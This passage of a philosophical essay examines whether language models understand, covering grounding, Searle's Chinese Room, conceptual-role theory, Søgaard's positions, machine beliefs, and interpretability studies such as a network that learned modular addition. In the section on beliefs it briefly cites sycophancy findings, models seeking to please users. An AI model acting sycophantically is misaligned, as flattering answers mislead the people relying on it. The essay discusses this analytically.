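Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the states of language models with the activity of edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex. This activity may represent edges, but it doesn't understand or know anything about them. Similarly, the insulin pump has a state that is about blood sugar, but it doesn't understand diabetes. Because the pump is a complete device, it avoids the objection that the cells are only parts of an animal, and that no part of a person understands anything either.

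Inferential understanding would require the pump's state to combine with other states. A high reading only makes the pump release more insulin. A nurse who sees the same reading can infer that the patient may be thirsty, or suspect a faulty sensor if the patient has eaten nothing all day.

Explanatory understanding would require the pump to represent how blood sugar depends on food, insulin and exercise. Chen and colleagues cite the philosopher James Woodward, who connects understanding with the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. The representation must also guide what the system does. We might hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if researchers found the law encoded in that person's brain.

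To gain all this, the pump would need more states and more ways of using them together, but not a new kind of connection to blood sugar.

It is much harder to say what would give an AI system conscious understanding, because no account of conscious experience is widely accepted. Some philosophers think that understanding requires something like the ability to imagine. Chen and colleagues give the example of learning that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, and then seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. The comparison seems to add something to the number. But people often feel that they understand things they can't explain, so that feeling isn't sufficient for understanding, although it might still be necessary.

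Experience could also be a way of gaining understanding rather than part of it. A mother might tell her 13-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is yet." If the daughter lacks only the internal model that people normally get from being in love, an AI system that got the same model another way would understand love as well as the mother does.

### The Chinese Room

Even if grounding isn't enough for understanding, it might be necessary. John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, seems to support this. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows the book, matching characters by their shapes, and sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the conversation. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded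 that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

The book couldn't be a list of questions and answers. With 3,000 characters, there are about 3.5 × 10⁶⁹ messages of 20 characters, and even a tiny fraction of them would be too many to print. The instructions would have to tell the man how to analyse each message and keep notes on what people had said. Searle meant his argument to cover any program, so it doesn't depend on the book being simple. But the picture of a man looking things up makes the room seem more like LOOK-UP than it could be.

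According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, and the understanding belongs to him, the book and the notes together. Chen and colleagues also allow that a group of systems might understand something that no member understands alone. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But his answer assumes that if anything in his head understands Chinese, he does. Asked in English about his breakfast, he might say he had eggs, while the memorised program produces a Chinese answer expressing a preference for noodles. The program's answers seem to express a different point of view from his, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the program understands it.

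In the robot reply, the program is connected to cameras and mechanical arms. Searle answered that signals from the cameras would reach him as more symbols he didn't understand, and that he wouldn't know that some of his own symbols moved the arms. Again, what he knows may be irrelevant. People can see even though the cells in their visual cortex don't know that their signals come from an eye.

Searle's answer to the robot reply makes the Chinese Room a poor argument that understanding requires grounding. If he is right, connecting the room to the world would still leave it without understanding, so the connection can't be all that was missing. Searle thought that understanding depended on the causal powers of brains. Harnad concluded instead that symbols must be grounded in the senses, which required him to reject Searle's dismissal of the robot reply.

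Søgaard notes that arguments of this kind rest on the hidden premise that syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, can neither constitute meaning nor be sufficient for it. Paul and Patricia Churchland discussed this premise in 1990. They compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce such waves, but they oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Similarly, failing to find understanding in a man who sorts characters by hand may be weak evidence that larger and faster systems lack it.

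### Meaning in the relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, even without reference. They rely on conceptual-role theory, according to which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, a state means "grandmother" partly because it leads from "Eve is Ann's grandmother" to "Eve is the mother of one of Ann's parents". Søgaard quotes them as saying that many terms that are meaningful to us "have no discernible referent at all". People understand the word "unicorn", for instance, even though no unicorn has ever caused anyone to say it.

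Piantadosi and Hill also hold that nobody can determine a model's meanings from its training data or objective alone, because conceptual roles depend on how its internal states relate to one another. Two identical networks therefore have the same conceptual roles whatever their histories. This account avoids the problem that duplicates cause for teleosemantics, but it can't use history to decide what a state is about.

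Without history, it is hard to explain how relations alone could connect a concept to one thing rather than another. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that several networks of properties can have the same structure. Suppose a learner knows that left and right are opposites, and that two quarter turns either way leave you facing backwards. If we swap the two words, everything the learner knows remains true. More text would help, such as a statement that most people write with their right hand, but the learner would then need to know what "hand" and "write" refer to.

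The learner could still reason perfectly about left and right. The gap would show only when someone asked the learner to turn left. Conceptual-role theory therefore explains inferential understanding well but referential understanding only partly.

People blind from birth provide some support for the theory. They can know that orange looks more like red than like green, and that drivers stop at a red light, and it would be strange to say that they don't understand colour words at all. But they have other senses and have touched many coloured things, so their case shows that someone can understand a word without perceiving what it names, not that a system could understand words without any connection to the world.

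### Understanding through other people's beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* claims that fine-tuned models represent human beliefs and not the world, but also argues that understanding doesn't have to be directed at the world. On this view, a model could understand diabetes even if none of its states were about blood sugar.

Suppose a historian studies what modern doctors believe about diabetes. If their beliefs are accurate and she knows them in enough detail, she can answer almost any question a doctor can, including what would happen if a patient missed a dose. This makes the claim plausible as far as abilities are concerned. But another historian might know just as much about the ancient theory that disease comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids. He would understand the theory and could predict what an ancient physician would prescribe, but this knowledge wouldn't give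 him an understanding of disease.

The difference between the historians suggests that a system whose states concern only beliefs understands those beliefs. It understands the world only if the beliefs are broadly right and it, or someone using it, treats them as a guide to the world. A defender could agree that the beliefs must be broadly right but deny that anything more is necessary.

Understanding can be somewhat inaccurate. Chen and colleagues describe a dispute over scientific idealisations such as the frictionless plane, which helps people understand real slopes even though none of them is frictionless. Some philosophers conclude that understanding doesn't have to be accurate. Even if they are right, this doesn't support the claim that understanding doesn't have to be directed at the world, because students apply the idealisation to real slopes.

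The need for a connection also varies with what the system is supposed to understand. Understanding a proof about prime numbers may require no connection to anything physical, but understanding a particular person is different. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Conversations with another patient, Alex B, would have left the system in the same state, but it has never talked to her. Many people would say that it understands Alex and not Alex B, and only its history can explain the difference. Yet if Alex B became its patient, it could presumably help her just as well. In this case, the connection determines whom the system understands but not what its understanding enables it to do.

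### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard finds five positions in the debate about language models and adds his own. The positions differ on whether models have inferential meaning, which comes from relations between pieces of text, and referential meaning, which connects words with things.

| Position | Proponents | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning | Basis for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
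| Syntax only | Searle; Bender and Koller | No | No | None |
| Inference only | Piantadosi and Hill | Yes | No | None |
| Structure | Søgaard, in earlier work | Yes | Yes | Internal relations that match the world |
| Community | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes | Yes | Links to human speakers and writers |
| Feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière, in their 2023 preprint | Yes | Chatbots only | Human responses |
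| Structure and community | Søgaard, in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Internal relations and outside links |

The classification leaves out explanatory and conscious understanding. It also fits some views badly, since Coelho Mollo and Millière say only that models' states can refer, not that models understand.

The syntax-only position depends on the premise that a system trained on the order of words can learn only patterns of order. Søgaard answers that models handle new text and are generally too small to memorise all their training data, so they must infer some things. To infer from "Ann bought a car" that Ann bought a vehicle, a model needs something equivalent to the knowledge that cars are vehicles. Defenders of the position could call that knowledge syntactic too. A model that separates nouns from verbs may look much like one that separates things from processes, so the dispute may be partly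 about how to use the word "syntactic".

Søgaard proposes that a language model has inferential meaning if training has given it a world model, which he defines as a broad network of concepts with recognisable relations between them. This seems too generous as a test of understanding, because a database such as WikiData can be a world model by that definition. A database only stores relations, such as the one between cars and vehicles, for somebody to use. A language model has a better claim to understanding if it uses such relations to produce its answers.

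The inference-only position depends on the assumption that text can't connect words with things. Søgaard's main evidence against it comes from translation. Researchers have trained a network to map word vectors from one language onto word vectors learned separately from another. A second network is trained to distinguish the mapped vectors from the other language's original vectors, and the mapping improves until the second network can't tell them apart. The researchers can then read off a bilingual dictionary, although neither network was trained on translations.

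This is impressive, but matching English words to Polish ones only connects words with other words. Søgaard also cites work that matched language models to vision models with very little help from paired examples. That is stronger evidence, although the researchers, not the language model, find the match, and the model may never use it. Søgaard claims only that models have "weak" referential meaning, a connection to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself. A supporter of the inference-only position could accept that claim.

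Anyone who bases reference on structure must assume that the right match between a system's internal relations and relations in the world can determine what a word refers to. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that such matches are too easy to find, because any collection with enough members has the required structure if we may choose any relations we like. Søgaard replies that distances between a model's vectors fix its internal relations, and that world models contain only relations people can recognise, such as one thing being a kind of another. This answers Newman, but it relies on people to pick out the relations that count.

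Søgaard also appeals to Shea's requirement that a match explain the system's success, and cites studies in which closer matches correlated with better performance. The philosopher Frances Egan objects that deciding which match best explains success is partly a practical choice, and that such a choice shouldn't determine what a state is about. Experiments like the one Williams proposes could also count against the structural position if disrupting a model's match with the world left its performance unchanged.

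The community position assumes that links to other speakers are enough for reference, whatever happens inside the model. Søgaard objects that these links can't explain everything about a trained network, because it also depends on the random weights it started from, which no speaker or text determines. But supporters want to explain only what the network's words refer to, and networks that start from different random weights often learn similar structures. Søgaard's model that learned only about full stops and capital letters is a more serious problem. Its words might still refer, but nobody would say that it understands them, which counts against using the community position as a theory of understanding.

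Those who think chatbots are the only language models that refer to things assume that human feedback provides something text can't. Clear evidence that pre-training alone can produce states that track facts, and not just wording, would count against this view. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since tentatively accepted that pre-training alone can do this in limited domains.

Søgaard assumes that structure and outside links can both determine reference. He suggests that structure works naturally for colour words and communicative chains for names. But the two can conflict. Suppose a model places "teal" where "maroon" belongs among its other colours. If structure determines reference, the model's word "teal" refers to maroon and the model has made no mistake. If its links to English speakers determine reference, the word refers to teal and the model is wrong about what teal looks like. Søgaard's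 position can't settle whether the model is mistaken unless one of the two takes priority.

### The enactive position

Enactivists don't appear in the table. Like Searle, most would deny that language models have either kind of meaning, but for a different reason. They hold that understanding grows out of sense-making, so better internal structure, human feedback or cameras would not be enough unless things also mattered to the system by its own standards. They might also reject the division between inferential and referential meaning, because it concerns words and vectors and leaves out what an organism is doing when it uses them.

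Their premise is that only a system that has to maintain itself can understand anything. Some medical cases cast doubt on this. After damage to certain structures deep in the brain, some patients sit for hours without doing anything or seeming to want anything, yet they can still answer questions sensibly and do well on tests of reasoning. If understanding required active concern, we would expect them to understand much less.

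Enactivists can reply that these patients are alive, and that they learned to understand things when those things mattered to them. This is a reasonable account of how people come to understand, but to exclude machines, enactivists also have to show that understanding can't arise in any other way. On an ability-based account of understanding, a machine without needs would count against this claim if it could explain unfamiliar events and correct its own explanations. An enactivist who rejects such accounts would say that the machine only produces explanations for others to understand.

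### Beliefs and desires

Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, and knowledge normally involves true belief. On that view, a language model needs beliefs as well as states with content to understand anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but that the evidence doesn't yet settle whether they have beliefs and desires. They are cautious because they hold that beliefs and desires must guide action in a reasonably stable way.

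According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. Beliefs and desires explain behaviour together. For example, we explain why someone opens a fridge by saying that they want milk and believe there is some inside, and neither state would explain the action alone.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's behavior could be explained by beliefs and desires even if it only writes text, because a person who could act only by writing would still have both. They also discuss experiments in which models played the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT offered more after playing the responder, while a later version's offers didn't change. This is weak evidence of planning, because a record of earlier rounds could make generous offers more probable without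 the model wanting anything.

Agents that write software provide better evidence. They can divide a request into steps, test their code, and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to remove it. Goldstein and Levinstein raise several doubts, including that the goals come from users and that agents often start each session with no memory of the last. But an employee's goals often come from other people too, and some agents now keep notes between sessions. A more difficult problem is that training, hidden instructions and the user's request may give an agent conflicting goals with no clear order of priority.

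Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour considerably, but it shouldn't change a belief. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This works well for a model that writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in another, but if the model gives different dates for the same battle in two conversations that differ only in phrasing, we would have to posit a new believer for every inconsistency.

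They also suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers. That would fit findings on sycophancy. But the explanation is useful only if it predicts which answers the model won't give, since almost any answer might please somebody. Goldstein and Levinstein call for experiments that vary the prompts and measure whether a model's plans stay coherent. If its apparent goals changed with irrelevant details, the case that it has desires would be much weaker.

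According to representationalism, a belief is an internal state with the right content and the right causal role, so researchers can look for beliefs inside a model as well as in its behaviour. One proposal is that a model with beliefs must distinguish claims it takes to be true from those it takes to be false, and use that distinction in deciding what to write. Some researchers report finding such a distinction in language models, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that these studies are flawed.

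Another difficulty comes from Grace Helton's theory that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it. She argues that people ought to revise their beliefs when they meet strong evidence against them, and that nobody can have a duty to do something they can't. A deployed model might seem to have no beliefs on this theory, because its weights are fixed. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can respond to corrections in the prompt, so its temporary activations could be beliefs even if the information stored in its weights could not. Such a belief would last only as long as the correction stayed in the prompt.

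Language models might understand something even if they have no beliefs. Chen and colleagues suggest extending theories that treat understanding as knowledge to cover states that aren't beliefs but have similar content about causes and explanations. On such a theory, a model could grasp why insulin lowers blood sugar without believing that it does. Saying this of a doctor would be very odd, because a doctor who grasps the explanation normally believes it.

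## Degrees of understanding and their mechanisms

A new question can show whether a program has memorised its answers or has a method, as it did with LOOK-UP and EQUATION. With a neural network, researchers can also examine how it produces its answers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use such evidence in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* to argue that understanding comes in degrees and that a language model can have some degrees without others.

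They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Factual understanding, which they call state-of-the-world understanding, connects things with one another. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule.

### Concepts and facts

Writers refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name or by description, such as "an orange bridge in San Francisco", and in hundreds of languages. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, a model has conceptual understanding of the bridge if all these references activate one feature and that feature affects what the model writes. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a candidate for such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. It responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures,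 and its strongest responses were all to this bridge rather than to bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers still dispute how reliably this method finds features that the model uses, and some of its results may be statistical artefacts. The effect of amplifying the bridge feature is better evidence that the model uses it than the autoencoder's output alone.

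These conditions are fairly easy to meet. The classifier that confused huskies with wolves had a score that responded to many different snowy pictures and determined its answers, but few people would say it understood snow. For Beckmann and Queloz, understanding a concept also requires connecting it with others, as a model does if its "cat" feature leads to features for "mammal" and "furry". The classifier doesn't meet this requirement, because its score led only to the word "wolf".

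Factual understanding adds connections that depend on how the world happens to be. In a transformer, these connections seem to lie mainly in the multi-layer perceptrons, parts of the network that process each token's vector separately using fixed weights. In a simplified picture, when a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, these weights add features for "in San Francisco", "opened in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". Interventions on real models support the view that these layers supply most stored facts.

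A fixed link between Marie Curie and physics is hard to distinguish from a database entry, so this tier is the weakest of the three as evidence of understanding. The evidence is stronger when a model updates its representation as things change. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of Othello-GPT, which tracks a board where one move can flip many pieces. Even this model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simpler methods were enough by then.

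### A network that learned to add

Principled understanding requires a circuit (a group of components that work together) that computes the right answers for a whole class of cases. Beckmann and Queloz don't count every general procedure as principled understanding. For example, many language models contain induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in a text, they make "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". They do the same for random tokens, so the procedure is general, but it doesn't explain or connect any facts.

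Their main example of a principle comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The team trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 on a "clock" with 113 hours. If a sum reaches 113, we subtract 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (30%), and the team tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication of size or order.

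The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Once the network had memorised the training pairs, its prediction loss did little to change it further. But the team also used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights unless the loss keeps them large. This penalises storing thousands of separate answers, and so favours a compact rule. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, grokking didn't occur. The rule's selected function therefore depended on more than getting the training answers right.

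Nanda and colleagues recovered the rule from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The frequency *k* is the number of times that counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle. The network then combines two numbers using the standard identities:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

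sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113.

One of the frequencies it used was 14, which makes each unit about 44.6 degrees. The number 55 is then six full turns plus 293.1 degrees, where the cosine is 0.39 and the sine is −0.92. The number 71 is eight full turns plus 286.7 degrees, where the cosine is 0.29 and the sine is −0.96. The first identity gives 0.39 × 0.29 − 0.92 × 0.96 = −0.77, and the second gives −0.64. These are the cosine and sine of 219.8 degrees, which is the angle for 13.

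The network scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the correct answer. A single frequency can't separate the answers well. At frequency 14, for example, eight steps make almost a full circle, so 21 scores nearly as high as 13. The network solves this by adding the scores from five frequencies. The table gives these scores for 55 + 71, counting all five equally for simplicity:

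| Frequency | 13 (correct) | 14 | 21 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than 29.

A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the real network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These results are unusually complete evidence that a network uses a particular method.

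The team also tracked the method during training and found that it had developed gradually, well before the jump in accuracy. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorised answers interfered with it. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed those answers. For a while, the network contained a rule that it couldn't yet apply reliably. On an ability-based account, it didn't yet understand modular addition, whereas on a purely model-based account, it may already have begun to.

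Beckmann and Queloz say the finished circuit functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it unifies many facts, rests on true identities and handles new cases. That seems too strong, because understanding may involve knowing what would happen if things were different. A child who understood clock arithmetic could work out that 55 + 71 is 12 on a clock with 114 hours. The network can't be given this problem, because the size of the clock isn't one of its inputs.

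Beckmann and Queloz accept a related limit. They call the circuit crystallised understanding, which is fixed by training, and contrast it with fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle during use. They cite the ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids and are usually harder for language models than for people. That evidence is now dated, because scores on the original puzzles rose sharply from December 2024, starting with OpenAI's o3 model. Higher scores are evidence of fluid ability, but they don't show what mechanism produces it.

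### Rules beside shortcuts

Large models rarely rely on a single circuit. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at roughly 92, a second that gives its last digit as 5, and a third that gives its last two digits as 95. Together, these produce the answer, 95. The same model uses at least two mechanisms to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Words like "plays" make sports in general more likely, while the name makes "basketball" more likely and other sports less likely.

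Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised text to unreliable shortcuts to general rules. A good mechanism doesn't always determine the model's answer. Researchers studying logical arguments found a circuit that tracked whether a conclusion followed, but mechanisms that responded to the subject matter could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits.

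Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that the mechanisms for recall and reasoning are partly separable. They distinguished weights that affect the loss across many inputs from weights that affect it for only a few. Removing the second kind suppressed verbatim recitation and answering from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text.

A model might have memorised 2 + 2, combine several general methods for 36 + 59, and guess poorly at the sum of two twenty-digit numbers. Saying that the model "understands addition" suggests that one thing explains all these answers. It is more informative to say which sums the model can work out by a general method, and whether it still uses that method's answer when a shortcut gives a different one.

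A memorised answer doesn't by itself count against understanding. Most adults know 7 × 8 by heart, but they could also work it out, and would correct themselves if they misremembered it. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on habits and rules of thumb. But they argue that people can override these and look for simpler principles that explain more, so a person's success gives us better reason than a language model's to expect success in new cases. In their view, language models seem to lack this kind of central control, although some have features that track their confidence.

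The difference is probably one of degree. People also tend to accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, and many never check a familiar method. A model that writes out a calculation, detects a mistake and revises its answer also overrides its first response, though it does so partly through the text it has written. The comparison therefore depends on how reliably a person or model checks, as well as on whether it uses shortcuts.

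### Concepts that a model can report

Evidence from models that companies offer to the public has grown since 2025. For example, researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that determines when to start a new line. It compares the number of characters written so far with the length of the line by rotating one representation relative to another, similar to how the small network uses angles.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Their method estimates how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones, and averages this effect over a thousand texts. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that generally makes the model more likely to produce that token.

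When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

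This is good evidence that the model uses factual connections and doesn't just store them. A second experiment, on concepts, replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China". This changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so one representation served several purposes. The result was less consistent across countries, months, animals and number words, where 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Number words did worst, perhaps because the model does arithmetic with small numbers elsewhere or because the method finds the wrong directions for them.

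When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order at successive layers. This shows that the model goes through the intermediate steps, but not what method it uses for each one. It is therefore weaker evidence of a principle than Nanda and colleagues had for their small network.

Gurnee and colleagues also found a clear case of parallel mechanisms. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model used one representation to talk about the language and another to write in it, so there is no simple answer to whether the altered model took the passage to be in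 Spanish or French.

The "global workspace" in the title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when many processes in the brain can use it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the representations they found have several of the same functions. The model can report them, bring them up when instructed, and reason with them. When the team split the model's representations of concepts into a reportable part and a remainder, the reportable part made up only 6–7% of the variation. Swapping only the reportable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when swapping only the remainder.

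They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and they don't claim that it has the full architecture that the theory attributes to the brain, such as clearly separate processors and feedback loops. Their method mainly finds concepts with one-token names, and it lists them without showing how they fit together. For example, you can't tell from a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" that spiders have eight legs. This is a serious gap for anyone who defines understanding as grasping connections, although the swaps show that the model makes some of the right connections.

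Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses by invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the neuroscientific theory of the global workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the two report that Anthropic's study was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the researchers.

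A shared set of representations would make a model more unified than Beckmann and Queloz's account suggests. But Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified what determines which concepts enter this set. They also haven't shown that it lets a general rule override a shortcut, which the comparison with human self-correction requires.

### Whether the tiers measure understanding

Beckmann and Queloz can defend their definition of understanding against the objection that it just describes what networks contain. They can say that it comes from earlier work on human understanding and that networks can fail to meet it. For example, halfway to its jump in accuracy, the addition network got every training pair right but still had no principled understanding that it could use.

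A pocket calculator is a harder case because its circuits add correctly by a general method, yet few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its method, whereas engineers gave the calculator one. But that would make understanding depend partly on how a system acquired its method, and the tiers describe only what the system has. They could instead accept that the calculator has a very narrow kind of understanding. It seems more natural to treat the tiers as components of understanding that a system can have without the others, such as a grasp of why the method works. This is compatible with Beckmann and Queloz's own conclusion that models have structures "functionally analogous" to core aspects of human understanding.

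Small networks may also be a poor guide to large ones. The addition network was trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, under strong weight decay, and had nothing else to learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that, even for this task, different training settings lead to different circuits.

Parts of the small network's method do appear in other models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found repeating features and the same kind of trigonometry in a different type of network, which learned to add from images. Several studies have found that language models also do ordinary addition partly by tracking remainders. But Claude 3.5 combines these methods with estimates of size, which the small network didn't need. The small network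 proves that training can produce a rule, but how often this happens in large models has to be studied in those models.

Researchers can also miss a rule that a network has learned. Networks that learned to multiply on a clock had seemed to use a much messier method than networks that learned to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the method looked messy because of the mathematical tool researchers chose. These networks turn multiplication into addition by treating numbers as powers of the same base and adding the exponents. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

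The same result strengthens the objection that we still need a theory of grounding to explain a circuit's content. If similar machinery can add or multiply, depending on what its symbols stand for, we can't tell from the machinery alone which it is doing. Even for addition, we could double every number on the 113-hour clock and every sum would remain true. For example, 55 + 71 = 13 would become 110 + 29 = 26. Because the network received the numbers as unordered symbols, nothing inside it determines whether one of them means 55 or 110.

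In pure mathematics this arguably doesn't matter, because the network has grasped the structure that all these labellings share. That argument doesn't extend to bridges and cities. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a feature could correlate with the Golden Gate Bridge without being about it, so they also require the feature to help explain the model's success. They cite Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that training gives such states functions. Their account of concepts is therefore subject to the same dispute over whether those functions concern the world or only text.

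A model trained only on novels about a fictional bridge could have the same kind of feature as a model trained on accounts of a real one, with the same kinds of links to a city, a date and a designer. Beckmann and Queloz would presumably deny that the first model had factual understanding, because they hold that understanding relies on real connections. But to find out whether the connections were real, they would have to check the world as well as the network.
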